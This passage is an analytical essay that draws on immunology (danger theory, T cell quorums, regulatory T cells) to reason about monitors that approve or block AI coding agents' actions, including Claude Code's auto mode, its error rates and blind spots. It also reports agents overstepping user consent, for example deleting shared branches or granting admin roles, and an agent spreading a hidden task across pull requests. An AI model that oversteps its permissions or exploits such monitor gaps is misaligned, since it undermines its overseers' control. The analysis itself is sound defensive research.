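Pradeu and Cooper's main complaint is that "danger" has no clear definition. Matzinger and her colleagues use it almost interchangeably with damage, stress, injury and several other terms. An organ transplant helps the patient, but Matzinger counts it as dangerous because surgery damages tissue. Allergies are harder to explain because pollen does no harm. Saying that the immune system mistakes pollen for a danger makes the theory circular, since any immune response would then be evidence of perceived danger. Pradeu and Cooper think the theory would be easier to test if it referred only to damage.

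The evidence for particular damage signals was also weak at the time. Heat-shock proteins, which cells make under stress, were the leading candidates, but bacterial contamination of the samples may have caused their apparent effects. Uric acid had better support, because removing it from mice reduced some T cell responses to injured cells.

More recently, Willmann and Moita (2025) combined the two kinds of evidence. In *Biological and clinical implications of a model of surveillance immunity*, they propose that the body uses microbial patterns to identify a microbe and signs of disrupted function to judge how much of a threat it poses. Their best example is the inflammasome, a protein complex that needs two signals to activate inflammatory molecules. Detecting a microbe can provide the first signal. The second is often a loss of potassium through the cell's outer membrane, as happens when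 a toxin from the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* damages the membrane. A harmless bacterium could provide the first signal without the second.

Willmann and Moita present the general model as a hypothesis, and it doesn't always require both signals. They think severe disruption may be enough by itself. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* lacks the usual receptors for microbial patterns but still defends itself effectively against infection.

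### The dendritic cell algorithm

Greensmith and colleagues describe a project that began in 2004, in which immunologists and computer scientists tried to use danger theory to build computer intrusion detectors with few false alarms. One result was the dendritic cell algorithm, which looks for suspicious items, such as running programs, by recording what else was happening on the machine at the time.

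The algorithm takes three kinds of measurement. A "PAMP" signal (named after Janeway's microbial patterns) is a definite sign of something abnormal, a danger signal is a probable sign of damage, and a safe signal is a probable sign of normal operation. The algorithm then works in four steps:

1. It creates a population of artificial cells and assigns each item it observes to one of them.
2. Each cell adds up the signals during its lifetime. PAMP and danger signals raise its total, and safe signals lower it.
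3. When its lifetime runs out, the cell reports its total and the items it collected, then starts again. Strong signals shorten the lifetime, so reports come sooner when a lot is happening.
4. The algorithm scores each type of item from the totals of all the cells that collected it.

Suppose three cells collected a file-copying program and had totals of 6, 4 and −1, while three others collected a text editor and had totals of −5, 2 and −6. If each program's score is the average of its cells' totals, the copying program scores 3 and the editor scores −3, so the copying program looks more suspicious.

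Unlike negative selection, the algorithm needs no training on normal behaviour, but someone still has to decide which measurements indicate danger and which indicate safety. *A Review on Immune-Inspired Node Fault Detection in Wireless Sensor Networks* makes the same objection to danger theory itself, which replaces the problem of telling self from nonself with that of telling danger from its absence.

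The algorithm can also flag a harmless program that happens to be running during an attack. Greensmith and colleagues suggest that some autoimmune disease may arise in a similar way, when a dendritic cell collects one of the body's own proteins alongside a pathogen and prompts an immune response against both.

Researchers have used the algorithm to detect port scans (probes for open services on a machine), insider attacks, and machines under an attacker's remote control. Greensmith and colleagues, who include its inventor, report low false-alarm rates in many of these cases but give no figures, so readers can't tell whether the algorithm outperformed LISYS. They also concede that early versions had too many random elements and settings to analyse properly, which led to a simpler version without the randomness.

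The algorithm adds up evidence and doesn't strictly require two signals. Its safe signal may be the more useful idea for monitors of AI agents, because it lets evidence that an action is legitimate cancel evidence that the action is dangerous.

### When two signals multiply error rates

Suppose a monitor blocks an action only if checks A and B both flag it. Its error rates are

false-alarm rate = f<sub>A</sub> × f<sub>B|A</sub> and recall = r<sub>A</sub> × r<sub>B|A</sub>,

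where f<sub>A</sub> is A's false-alarm rate and f<sub>B|A</sub> is the share of A's false alarms that B also flags. Likewise, r<sub>A</sub> is A's recall and r<sub>B|A</sub> is the share of A's correct flags that B also flags.

If two checks each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and a recall of 90%, and their errors are independent, blocking only when both flag an action gives a false-alarm rate of 0.25% and a recall of 81%. Raising one check's threshold until its false-alarm rate reached 0.25% would cut its recall to about 55% under the equal-variance model. Adding a second independent check can therefore be far better than making the first one stricter. But if the second check always agrees with the first, it adds nothing, and the false-alarm rate stays at 5%.

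The two checks' errors have to be independent among harmless actions and, separately, among harmful ones. Across all actions, the checks should agree more often than they would by chance, since both respond to harm.

Two checks often raise false alarms on the same kinds of action. If 10% of harmless actions were administrative commands, and each check flagged 41% of those and 1% of the rest, each would flag 5% of harmless actions overall. Even if the checks erred independently within each group, 1.7% of harmless actions would trigger both, almost seven times the 0.25% given by multiplying 5% by 5%.

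Requiring another signal before blocking can't raise a monitor's recall. If two checks each catch 90% of harmful actions, a monitor that requires both to flag an action will catch between 80% and 90%, however their errors are related. With three independent checks of the same recall, all required to agree, it would catch 73%, and with five it would catch 59%.

The designers of Slips, a system that detects and blocks network intrusions, apply this reasoning to immune-inspired defences. They allow one strong signal to trigger quick, temporary containment, but want at least two independent confirmations before any disruptive response, typically one of a known attack technique and one of damage. They warn that two signals computed from the same data count as only one.

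### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic described auto mode in March 2026. It has two stages, and the second can clear actions that the first has flagged.

Most actions never reach the monitor. In Anthropic's March design, Claude Code immediately allows tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. It also allows actions that the user's rules permit, but ignores rules so broad that they would let almost any command skip the check. Edits inside the project folder are allowed too, because the user can review them through version control. The monitor checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and file changes elsewhere on the machine.

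Anthropic's current documentation, *permission modes*, describes the same basic order, except that edits to certain protected files go to the monitor even when a user's rule allows them. An earlier outside stress test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found a higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the monitor didn't check file edits.

The first stage answers yes or no without reasoning, and Anthropic instructs it to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags an action, the second stage reads the same input with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and makes the decision. The reasoning, which takes more compute, therefore runs on only a small share of actions.

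Both stages read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results, which could mislead them. Without the tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named, the monitor can't determine whether the agent found the job's name in a search or made it up. Anthropic accepted this drawback.

#### Error rates on three test sets

Anthropic measured false alarms on real tool calls by its own employees and misses on two sets of harmful actions:

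| Test set | Cases | Error measured | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls | 10,000 | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data thefts | 1,000 | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An employee refused each of the 52 overreaching actions or somebody flagged it later. The set therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

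The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first stage flags. It also clears about 11% of the flagged overreaching actions. Suppose the monitor checks a million actions, 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and the harmful ones resemble those 52:

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Harmful actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 85,000 | 4,000 |
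| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 1,000 times as much as a false alarm | 91,600 | 21,000 |

Blocking nothing would do 100,000 units of harm, so the first stage alone would be barely better than no monitor when misses and false alarms are weighted this way. The second stage avoids about 81,000 false alarms and adds about 10 misses. It is worth having unless a miss does more than roughly 7,800 times as much harm as a false alarm, which could be true if a production database with no backup were lost.

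#### What 52 cases can show

The 17% miss rate comes from about 9 misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval (by Wilson's method) is wide, from about 9% to 30%. In the example above, the monitor could therefore miss from 9 to 30 harmful actions, and the total cost could range from about 13,000 to 34,000. Precision would stay close to 2% throughout, because it depends mostly on false alarms, which Anthropic measured on far more cases.

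The first stage's rate of 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases out of 52, so it may be an average over several runs. Three or four misses would give intervals that together run from 2% to 18%, which overlaps with the interval for both stages. The second stage clearly adds misses, since it only reviews flagged actions and can't recover a harmful action that the first stage let through, but it's uncertain how many it adds.

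#### Newer figures

Anthropic hasn't published newer figures for how often the monitor misses real overreach or flags ordinary work by mistake. The March figures come from a monitor running on the model Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Sonnet 5.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary permission request. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's 11% miss rate doesn't replace the 17% figure, because real overreach is often less obviously dangerous than the planted commands.

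Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After seeing some of the successful attacks, Anthropic gave the monitor more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the revised monitor caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught, which is good evidence that the changes work on new attacks. But Anthropic doesn't report either version's false-alarm rate, so some of the gain could have come from flagging more actions overall rather than from better distinguishing attacks from harmless actions.

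In another test, by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. The latest models resisted almost as well without auto mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so the test could show little benefit from the monitor.

Anthropic also says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, include a block, and treats this as a sign that the monitor is useful. False alarms alone could explain the figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action, a harmless session with 26 independently checked actions has a 10% chance of at least one block.

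### Why a second reading is not a second witness

Auto mode's two stages resemble costimulation in that a flag leads to a block only if the second stage confirms it. However, a T cell's two signals come from different sources, since its receptor responds to the peptide and CD28 responds to the state of the cell displaying the peptide. Auto mode's stages both read the same text, so neither has access to a crucial fact that the text omits.

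Anthropic's results don't show how independent the stages are, because the second stage never reviews actions that the first has passed. The second stage might have had the same error rates if it had reviewed every action. In that case, the first stage would save computation without making the monitor more accurate, which would still meet Anthropic's main stated goal of efficiency.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a monitor gets new evidence. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to clear out old build files and recompile. In one project the standard command deletes only files the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code, because the build instructions differ. A monitor that reads only the request and the command can't tell the two projects apart.

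The Caper system runs each command in an isolated container with no network access and holds back the output. It then gives a separate language model a short report of what the command did, including which files changed, whether it read any passwords and whether it tried to connect to anything. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, it restores the container to its earlier state and tells the agent why. The immune system often gets its second signal only after some cells have died, a loss the body can usually withstand. Caper lets a monitor see the damage while it is still confined to the container and can be undone.

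To test Caper, Wu and colleagues built 102 dangerous tasks and gave each a harmless twin with the same request and command. Only the code that the command ran was different. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. They then varied what the approving model could read:

| Evidence for the approving model | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
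| The full conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The conversation and the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but it didn't reduce false alarms. Observing them almost eliminated false alarms and still prevented most of the harm, while raising the average cost of a task only from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

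When Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's own monitor with Caper inside Claude Code, harmful outcomes on these tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. They had designed the tasks so that the command's text would not reveal the harm, which favours Caper. On a broader set of 682 coding tasks, the reduction was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%. They didn't test attackers who adapt to Caper. Caper also can't undo anything that happens outside its container. If an agent tried to delete branches on a shared server, Caper would record only a failed attempt to connect.

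Claude Code now collects some independent evidence. Before a command that might discard unsaved work, it runs a Git status check and gives the result to the monitor. The agent doesn't write this evidence and so can't slant it.

### Evidence of consent

Most of the misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent rather than danger, so better evidence about an action's effects wouldn't fix them. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the monitor treated that as permission for the new one.

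A monitor can often recognize danger from the command alone, but judging consent can require knowing what the user meant by a short phrase such as "clean up the PR". In more than half of the missed cases of real overreach, the first stage flagged the action and the second stage cleared it. Longer reasoning may give a monitor more chances to find something that resembles permission, though Anthropic doesn't report how many consent errors arose at each stage.

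Requiring a second danger detector to agree before blocking would make this worse, since it could only add misses. Consent works like the safe signal in the dendritic cell algorithm because it cancels an alarm that would otherwise stand. A T cell does not respond without its second signal, but a monitor should block a dangerous action unless permission is clear. The monitor therefore needs stronger evidence of permission before it clears an action.

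Anthropic's current documentation sets a stricter standard of this kind. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the specific thing that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history) isn't enough, because it doesn't name the branch. An approval covers only one action unless the user clearly makes it a standing one.

Anthropic hasn't published error rates for this rule, and in March it said that every change of wording it had tried for the consent problem did more harm than good. Whether a stricter rule is worthwhile depends on how many false alarms it adds. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, cutting the miss rate from 17% to 8.5% would be worthwhile as long as the false-alarm rate stayed below about 1.25%, roughly three times its March level.

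The most direct source of new evidence about consent is the user. In the branch example, the agent could list the shared branches it plans to delete and ask whether the user wants to delete them. If the user reads the list, the answer would settle whether they consent to those deletions, which can't be determined by rereading "clean up old branches".

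## Combining weak signals across detectors and over time

Asking the user can settle a doubtful action, but asking about every one would bring back the constant prompts that monitors are meant to avoid. Most suspicious signs are also too weak to justify an interruption. A monitor can make better use of weak signs by combining several detectors' verdicts on the same run or by adding up evidence over many actions, and T cells appear to do both.

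### How T cells form a quorum

Some self-reactive T cells inevitably escape the thymus, because each cell meets only some of the body's own molecules there. Assuming a million different receptors in circulation, Levine (2014) estimates a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that none would ever react to the body. That corresponds to about nine expected reactions (e<sup>−9.2</sup> is roughly 1 in 10,000), yet most people don't have an autoimmune disease.

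Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty (2013) proposed in *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* that the T cell population, not any single cell, determines whether an attack begins. An activated T cell releases the growth signal IL-2, and nearby regulatory T cells absorb it. The response grows only if enough T cells activate close together to release IL-2 faster than the regulatory cells absorb it. In Mora and Walczak's account of the model, about 10 to 30 T cells recognise a typical self peptide after selection in the thymus and 50 to 100 recognise a foreign one, so the best quorum is about 40.

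A quorum, the minimum number of T cells that must activate to trigger a response, turns a small difference in each cell's chance of activating into a large difference in the chance of a response. Yin, Melton and colleagues (2023) give a deliberately contrived example in *How persistent infection overcomes peripheral tolerance mechanisms to cause T cell-mediated autoimmune disease*. A foreign peptide activates each T cell with probability 0.5, and a self peptide does so with probability 0.4. If all ten of ten cells must activate, the foreign peptide is about nine times as likely as the self peptide to trigger a response, but it does so only 0.1% of the time. In a more realistic case with 1,000 cells and a quorum of 450, the foreign peptide would trigger a response 99.9% of the time and the self peptide 0.1% of the time, provided that the cells activate independently.

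Later experiments support the idea of a quorum, but not yet its role in telling self from foreign. In *Induction of CD4 T cell memory by local cellular collectivity*, Polonsky, Rimer and colleagues activated mouse T cells in tiny wells and filmed them for four days. Few cells became precursors of memory cells, which persist after an infection, in wells that started with one or two cells, but most did in wells that started with more than seven. The change became much more common once about 30 cells were interacting, and blocking IL-2 reduced it. Zenke, Palm and colleagues (2020) found that local density also determines whether activated killer T cells keep multiplying. Gai reported in a 2026 conference talk, *Multicellular Control of T cell Responses*, that a protein with many different peptides produced dense clusters of activated T cells in mouse lymph nodes, while a protein with few did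 not.

Mora and Walczak object that the starting numbers vary too much for one fixed quorum. Before selection, the number of T cells that recognise a peptide can differ 10- to 100-fold between peptides. If 200 cells recognise a self peptide and the thymus removes half of them, 100 remain, as many as for a foreign peptide that started with 100 and lost none. With a quorum of 40, T cells would attack both. Some other mechanism must therefore limit the absolute number of cells that can attack each self peptide.

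A quorum also works only if the thymus has already removed most self-reactive cells. Bretscher (2022) argues in *An integrated view of immunological tolerance* that self-reactive cells normally leave the thymus one or a few at a time, and that a lone cell shuts down when it meets its target. If most self-reactive cells left the thymus, there would be enough of them to activate one another.

### Voting among monitors

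Suppose five detectors each flag 10% of harmless runs and 60% of harmful ones, and their errors are independent within each group. If each detector flags a run with probability p, the chance that at least k of the five flag it is

Σ<sub>j=k…5</sub> C(5, j) × p<sup>j</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>5−j</sup>,

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j detectors from five.

| Flags required | False-alarm rate | Recall |
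|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 34% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 8% |

Requiring three of the five detectors to flag cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.9%, less than a tenth of one detector's rate, and also raises recall, which could never increase if all five had to agree. Making one detector strict enough to reach 0.9% would cut its recall to about 20% under the equal-variance model.

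The equivalent of Bretscher's condition here is that majority voting reduces errors only if each detector is right more than half the time. If each of five independent detectors flagged 60% of harmless runs, requiring three flags would raise the false-alarm rate to 68%.

Voting also discards information, because a score far above a detector's threshold counts the same as one that barely reaches it. Under the equal-variance model, averaging the five scores and applying one threshold would catch about 85% of harmful runs at the same 0.9% false-alarm rate.

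Neither method suits a set of specialized detectors. If one detector looks for stolen passwords and another for deleted files, the password detector's failure to flag a deletion is not evidence that the deletion is safe. A T cell quorum avoids this problem by counting only the cells that respond, so cells whose receptors don't fit the peptide don't affect the result.

### How shared errors shrink the gain

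The five detectors would do much worse if they made the same mistakes. In the simplest case, all five give one shared verdict on some fraction ρ of runs and judge the rest independently. The correlation between any two detectors, within harmless runs or within harmful ones, is then ρ. Requiring three flags gives:

| Correlation | False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 2.7% | 67% |
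| 0.56 | 6.0% | 64% |
| 1 | 10% | 60% |

Even a correlation of 0.2 triples the false alarms.

The two middle values are close to what Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured among language models that judge which of two answers is better. They convert n correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Ten judges built from five small open models had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they were worth about 3.5 independent judges. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 5 (1/0.21). Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together were worth only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective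 Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss, with nine judges worth between 2.0 and 2.4.

It is less clear how to choose models that err differently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues also found that accurate models shared more errors, but in their tests the errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated (0.42) as those of three Google models (0.40). Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and still found correlated errors.

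Mixing strong and weak models made the judges more independent. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, and adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But independence helps only if the judges are accurate enough. On one set of questions, the mixed group's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. On a second set, the mixed group did better, 71.3% to 68.0%.

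To measure how correlated the monitors' errors are, an operator needs runs that people have labelled. Checking how often the monitors agree isn't enough, since when they agree they may all be right or all be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that error estimates made from agreement alone become unreliable when models share errors.

All these figures come from judges of written answers, and the errors of agent monitors could be more or less correlated. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) tested twelve monitors that approve or block an agent's payments. They used small models from four families, and each read one of three sources, such as the invoice or the company's own record of the supplier. When monitors wrongly approved fraudulent payments, the errors depended on the source they read and not on their model family, so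 one false document misled only the monitors that read it.

Zanolini therefore counted sources instead of votes, and let a payment through only if the monitors approving it had read at least two different sources. This rule was as safe as the best rule that counted votes, and blocked 0.9% of correct payments compared with 7.4%. No rule for combining the twelve language models withstood every attack in the study, but adding an ordinary program that compares the payment's details with the records fixed this for the attacks tested.

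Payments suit this approach because companies keep several independent records of them. In the branch example, a second voter that looked up who last worked on each branch would add more information than another model reading the same command.

### Adding up evidence during a run

A monitor that checks every action gets many chances to raise a false alarm. If the false-alarm rate is f per action and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n harmless actions is

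1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

Anthropic measured a false-alarm rate of 0.4% for Claude Code's monitor. At that rate, a monitor would flag about 4% of harmless sessions with 10 checks, about 33% with 100 checks, and about 87% with 500 checks. To flag only 1% of harmless 100-action sessions, a monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01% per action. At that rate, the monitor with d′ = 3 catches only 24% of harmful actions.

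The alternative is to set a threshold for the run as a whole. Claude Code does this crudely by handing control back after repeated blocks. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a more exact method during the Second World War, called the sequential probability ratio test. It starts at 1 and multiplies by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. If α is the acceptable false-alarm rate for a whole run and β the acceptable miss rate, the test stops at one of two limits:

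- flag the run when the product reaches (1 − β) / α
- clear the run when the product falls to β / (1 − α).

With α = 1% and β = 10%, the limits are 90 and about 0.1. In the branch example, with invented likelihood ratios, the test might go as follows:

| Action | Likelihood ratio | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Lists the branches on the user's machine | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Lists the branches on the shared server | 2 | 1.6 |
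| Selects shared branches by name, without checking who uses them | 5 | 8 |
| Writes a script to delete them | 4 | 32 |
| Asks to run the script | 3 | 96: flag |

No single action reaches the ratio of 10 that the earlier rule required, so a monitor that evaluated each action separately would have let the script run. Suppose the agent had asked which branches the user meant (ratio 0.1) and then deleted only those (ratio 0.5). The product would have fallen from 1.6 to 0.16 and then to 0.08, and the test would have cleared the run.

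If the likelihood ratios are right, the chance that their product ever reaches 90 in a harmless run is at most 1 in 90, however long the run lasts. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that, for independent observations from the same distribution, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. But an agent's actions are rarely independent. Writing a deletion script and asking to run it are largely the same evidence, so a monitor that counts both in full overstates the evidence, just as it would by treating correlated votes as independent. Each ratio should measure only the evidence that an action adds to the actions before it.

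#### When a run turns bad partway through

Wald's test assumes that a run is either harmful or harmless from the start. But an agent may work properly for 50 actions and then read a web page with planted instructions. If each of those 50 actions had a ratio of 0.8, the test would have cleared the run at the eleventh and ended. Removing the lower limit wouldn't help much, because the product would have fallen to about 0.000014 after 50 actions, and five suspicious actions with a ratio of 3 would raise it only to about 0.003.

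The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, fixes this by not letting good behaviour build up credit. Whenever the product falls below 1, the test resets it to 1. Statisticians usually write this with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + ln L<sub>t</sub>),

where L<sub>t</sub> is the likelihood ratio of action t. After the 50 harmless actions S is still 0, so five actions with a ratio of 3 take the product to 243, well past 90.

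The constant resets give harmless runs more chances to reach the limit. Over n actions, the chance of a false alarm is at most n divided by the limit. Keeping that chance below 1% in a 100-action session may therefore require a limit as high as 10,000. If each action has a ratio of 3, reaching that limit takes nine actions instead of five.

Such a delay may be acceptable for harm that builds up slowly. Pramod and colleagues cite a study by Hills and colleagues (2026) of an agent that spread a hidden task over several pull requests. Giving monitors more history was not enough to catch it, and the only monitor that did kept track of the build-up. But the harm window for a prompt injection is typically two messages long. For the running total to reach 10,000 in that time, each message would need a ratio of about 100, which is strong enough evidence to act on alone. A monitor should therefore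 keep a threshold for single actions alongside the running total.

A T cell's receptor does something similar to CUSUM within seconds. Binding to a peptide starts a chain of chemical steps that quickly reverse if the peptide detaches, a process called kinetic proofreading. *T cell decision-making decodes the dynamic antigenic landscape* (Eizenberg-Magar, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that imitated binding by using light to control how long receptors stayed clustered. The T cells responded only when the clusters had a half-life of about eight seconds or more. Many brief contacts with self peptides don't trigger an attack, because the chemical steps reverse after each one.

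### Responding to change instead of level

Over longer periods, the immune system seems to get used to constant signals. In the theory of dynamic tuning, each stimulus sets off both activation and restraint, and a steady stimulus lets the restraint catch up. The discontinuity theory, which Pradeu and two colleagues proposed in 2013, goes further and holds that the immune system responds mainly to how fast its surroundings change.

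Regulatory T cells could produce this effect. Eizenberg-Magar and colleagues describe a model in which a peptide activates attacking T cells quickly and regulatory ones more slowly. If the amount of the peptide jumps or rises in a straight line, the attack flares up and then dies down. If it grows exponentially, as a multiplying virus does, the attack continues. The model could explain why the body tolerates a steady supply of self peptides, and why a slowly growing tumour can escape. Allergies fit the model less well, since people can become allergic after weeks or months of low exposure. Eizenberg-Magar and colleagues say the evidence on changing stimuli is still limited.

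An adaptive monitor can work in much the same way by comparing activity with a moving baseline. Suppose an agent normally uploads 20 files a day. The monitor moves its baseline a tenth of the way towards the latest count each day, and raises an alarm if the count is at least 30 above the baseline. When a team adds a legitimate report that brings uploads to 100 a day, the monitor raises an alarm on each of the first ten days and then stops, without anyone having to write an exception for the report.

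But the baseline would have adjusted to the 80 extra files, and the alarms would have stopped on the same day, even if those files had been customer records going to the wrong address. Slow growth might never raise an alarm. If a faulty script uploaded two more files each day than the day before, the baseline would trail the count by at most 20, and after a year the agent would be uploading 750 files a day.

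Chronic infection is also difficult for the immune theories to explain. Cytomegalovirus stays in the body for life, usually without symptoms, and provides a fairly stable stimulus. If T cells responded only to change, they should stop responding to it. But Mora and Walczak point out that a large and growing share of T cells target the virus. They suggest that the response may settle at a high level instead of returning to zero, but nobody has tested this quantitatively.

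A prolonged immune response carries its own risk of autoimmunity. In Yin and colleagues' simulations, the longer an infection lasts, the more of the pathogen's peptides T cells target. Some of those T cells also react weakly to the body's own peptides, and once activated they need less stimulation to react again. Eventually there may be enough of them to reach the quorum for attacking the body. This could help explain why multiple sclerosis can follow infection with the Epstein–Barr virus, often years later, and why most infected people never develop the disease.

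*The Impact of T Cell Intrinsic Antigen Adaptation on Peripheral Immune Tolerance* reports that, in mice, T cells that had adapted to a persistent self molecule could still cause autoimmune disease. They did far less harm in mice that also had a normal population of other T cells.

A monitor needs a similar second restraint. The operator can let it adapt to the volume of ordinary work but keep fixed limits on outcomes that are harmful however rarely they occur, such as sending customer records outside the company. For everything else, the baseline should move only after a person has found out why the activity changed. In the upload example, that person would only need to check where the 80 extra files were going.

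## Choosing between blocking, warning and human review

When a jump in an agent's uploads raises an alarm, the monitor can respond mildly by asking a person to find out why, or it can block the uploads or end the run. These responses do different amounts of damage when the alarm is false, so each needs its own threshold.

### A ladder of responses

Under the cost rule, a gentler response needs less evidence because it wastes less time when the alarm is false. The table applies the rule to the branch deletion, where stopping the command saves a colleague's day of work (480 minutes). The times lost to false alarms are rough guesses.

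| Response | What happens | Time lost if the action was harmless | Lowest probability of harm that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The monitor records the action for later review | None | Any |
| Warn | The agent reads a warning and decides whether to go on | 3 seconds | 0.02% |
| Refuse one action | The action doesn't run, and the agent tries something else | 30 seconds | 0.1% |
| Ask the user | The action waits for an answer | 5 minutes | 1% |
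| Pause | The whole run waits for a reviewer | 30 minutes | 6% |
| End the run | The agent stops and loses its unfinished work | 2 hours | 20% |

The figure for warnings assumes the agent follows half of the correct ones. Asking the user is more burdensome than refusing, but it is the only response in the table that can confirm whether the user wanted the deletion.

Suppose the deletion gets a score that is 500 times as common among harmful actions as among harmless ones. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, the deletion has about a 5% chance of being harmful. Allowing it would lose about 24 minutes on average (5% of 480). Refusing it would lose less than half a minute. Ending the run would lose 114 minutes (95% of two hours), almost five times as much as allowing the deletion. The score therefore justifies refusing the deletion but not ending the run.

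Ending the run needs even stronger evidence than the table suggests, because refusing the deletion would already save the branches and ending the run would prevent only later harm. Suppose one in four agents that tried to make a harmful deletion would later do as much damage in some other way. Ending the run would then save an average of 120 minutes when the alarm was right and waste about 120 when it was wrong, so the alarm would need at least a 50% chance of being right.

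One monitor can use both thresholds. With d′ = 3, the threshold for refusing an action flags 77% of harmful actions and 1.2% of harmless ones. The threshold for ending a run flags about 6% of harmful actions and about 2 in a million harmless ones.

The best response to a 5% chance of harm depends on the size of the loss and whether anyone can reverse it. If GitHub could restore the branches in two minutes, letting the deletion run would lose six seconds on average, less than a refusal would, so the monitor should just log it. If the command would erase a production database that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild, ending the run would be worthwhile even if the chance of harm were only 0.8%. If a reviewer is available, pausing the agent would usually be better than ending the run, because it stops the agent just as completely and keeps its work.

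### Refusing an action without stopping the agent

Claude Code's auto mode mostly refuses actions and lets the agent look for a safer path. Anthropic gives an internal example in which an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to grant a role with full administrative control. The monitor blocked that role, but the agent could still have set up a narrower one.

Anthropic argues that false alarms are "survivable" if they don't end the run. At its measured false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a harmless session with 100 checks averages 0.4 false alarms. If each wastes half a minute, the average session loses 12 seconds. A third of these sessions would end early if every false alarm stopped the run.

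According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in auto mode goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals, but the total keeps accumulating through the session. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action they are asked about.

In the March 2026 design, reaching either limit ended the run if no user was present. Under the current rules, the action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. This does less damage when the monitor is wrong, but it leaves the agent running after repeated signs of trouble that no one knows about.

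Independent false alarms would almost never reach the limit of three consecutive blocks or twenty in a session. At a rate of 0.4%, the chance of false alarms on three given checks in a row is about 1 in 16 million, and a session would need about 5,000 checks on average to collect twenty. But if a monitor wrongly flags half of a team's database migrations, the chance that it blocks three given migrations in a row is 1 in 8. According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean the monitor lacks context about the user's systems. The user often has that context, so repeated blocks are a good reason to ask them.

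In most sessions, an agent whose action is blocked now gets the fixed phrase "Blocked by classifier" instead of a written explanation, which probably makes it harder for the agent to find a safer approach.

### How regulatory T cells restrain an attack

The immune system also has to keep its responses in proportion, and it relies heavily on regulatory T cells to do this. Most of them arise in the thymus, from cells that bind self peptides strongly but don't die. Others develop later in the body's tissues. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) lists several ways they suppress other T cells: by direct contact, by releasing calming signals such as IL-10, or by absorbing IL-2, as in the quorum model. They also help wind down the immune response once an infection is over.

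#### The discoveries behind the 2025 Nobel Prize

In the 1970s many immunologists believed in "suppressor T cells", but the field collapsed after gene sequencing showed that a stretch of DNA central to the theory didn't exist. Shimon Sakaguchi kept looking for such cells because of an older experiment in which mice developed autoimmune disease after their thymus was removed at three days old, which should have weakened their immune systems.

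In 1995, Sakaguchi's team injected helper T cells into mice that had no T cells of their own. When the researchers removed the cells carrying a protein called CD25 before the injection, the mice developed autoimmune disease in the thyroid, stomach, pancreas and other organs. Giving the mice CD25-carrying cells soon after the injection prevented the disease.

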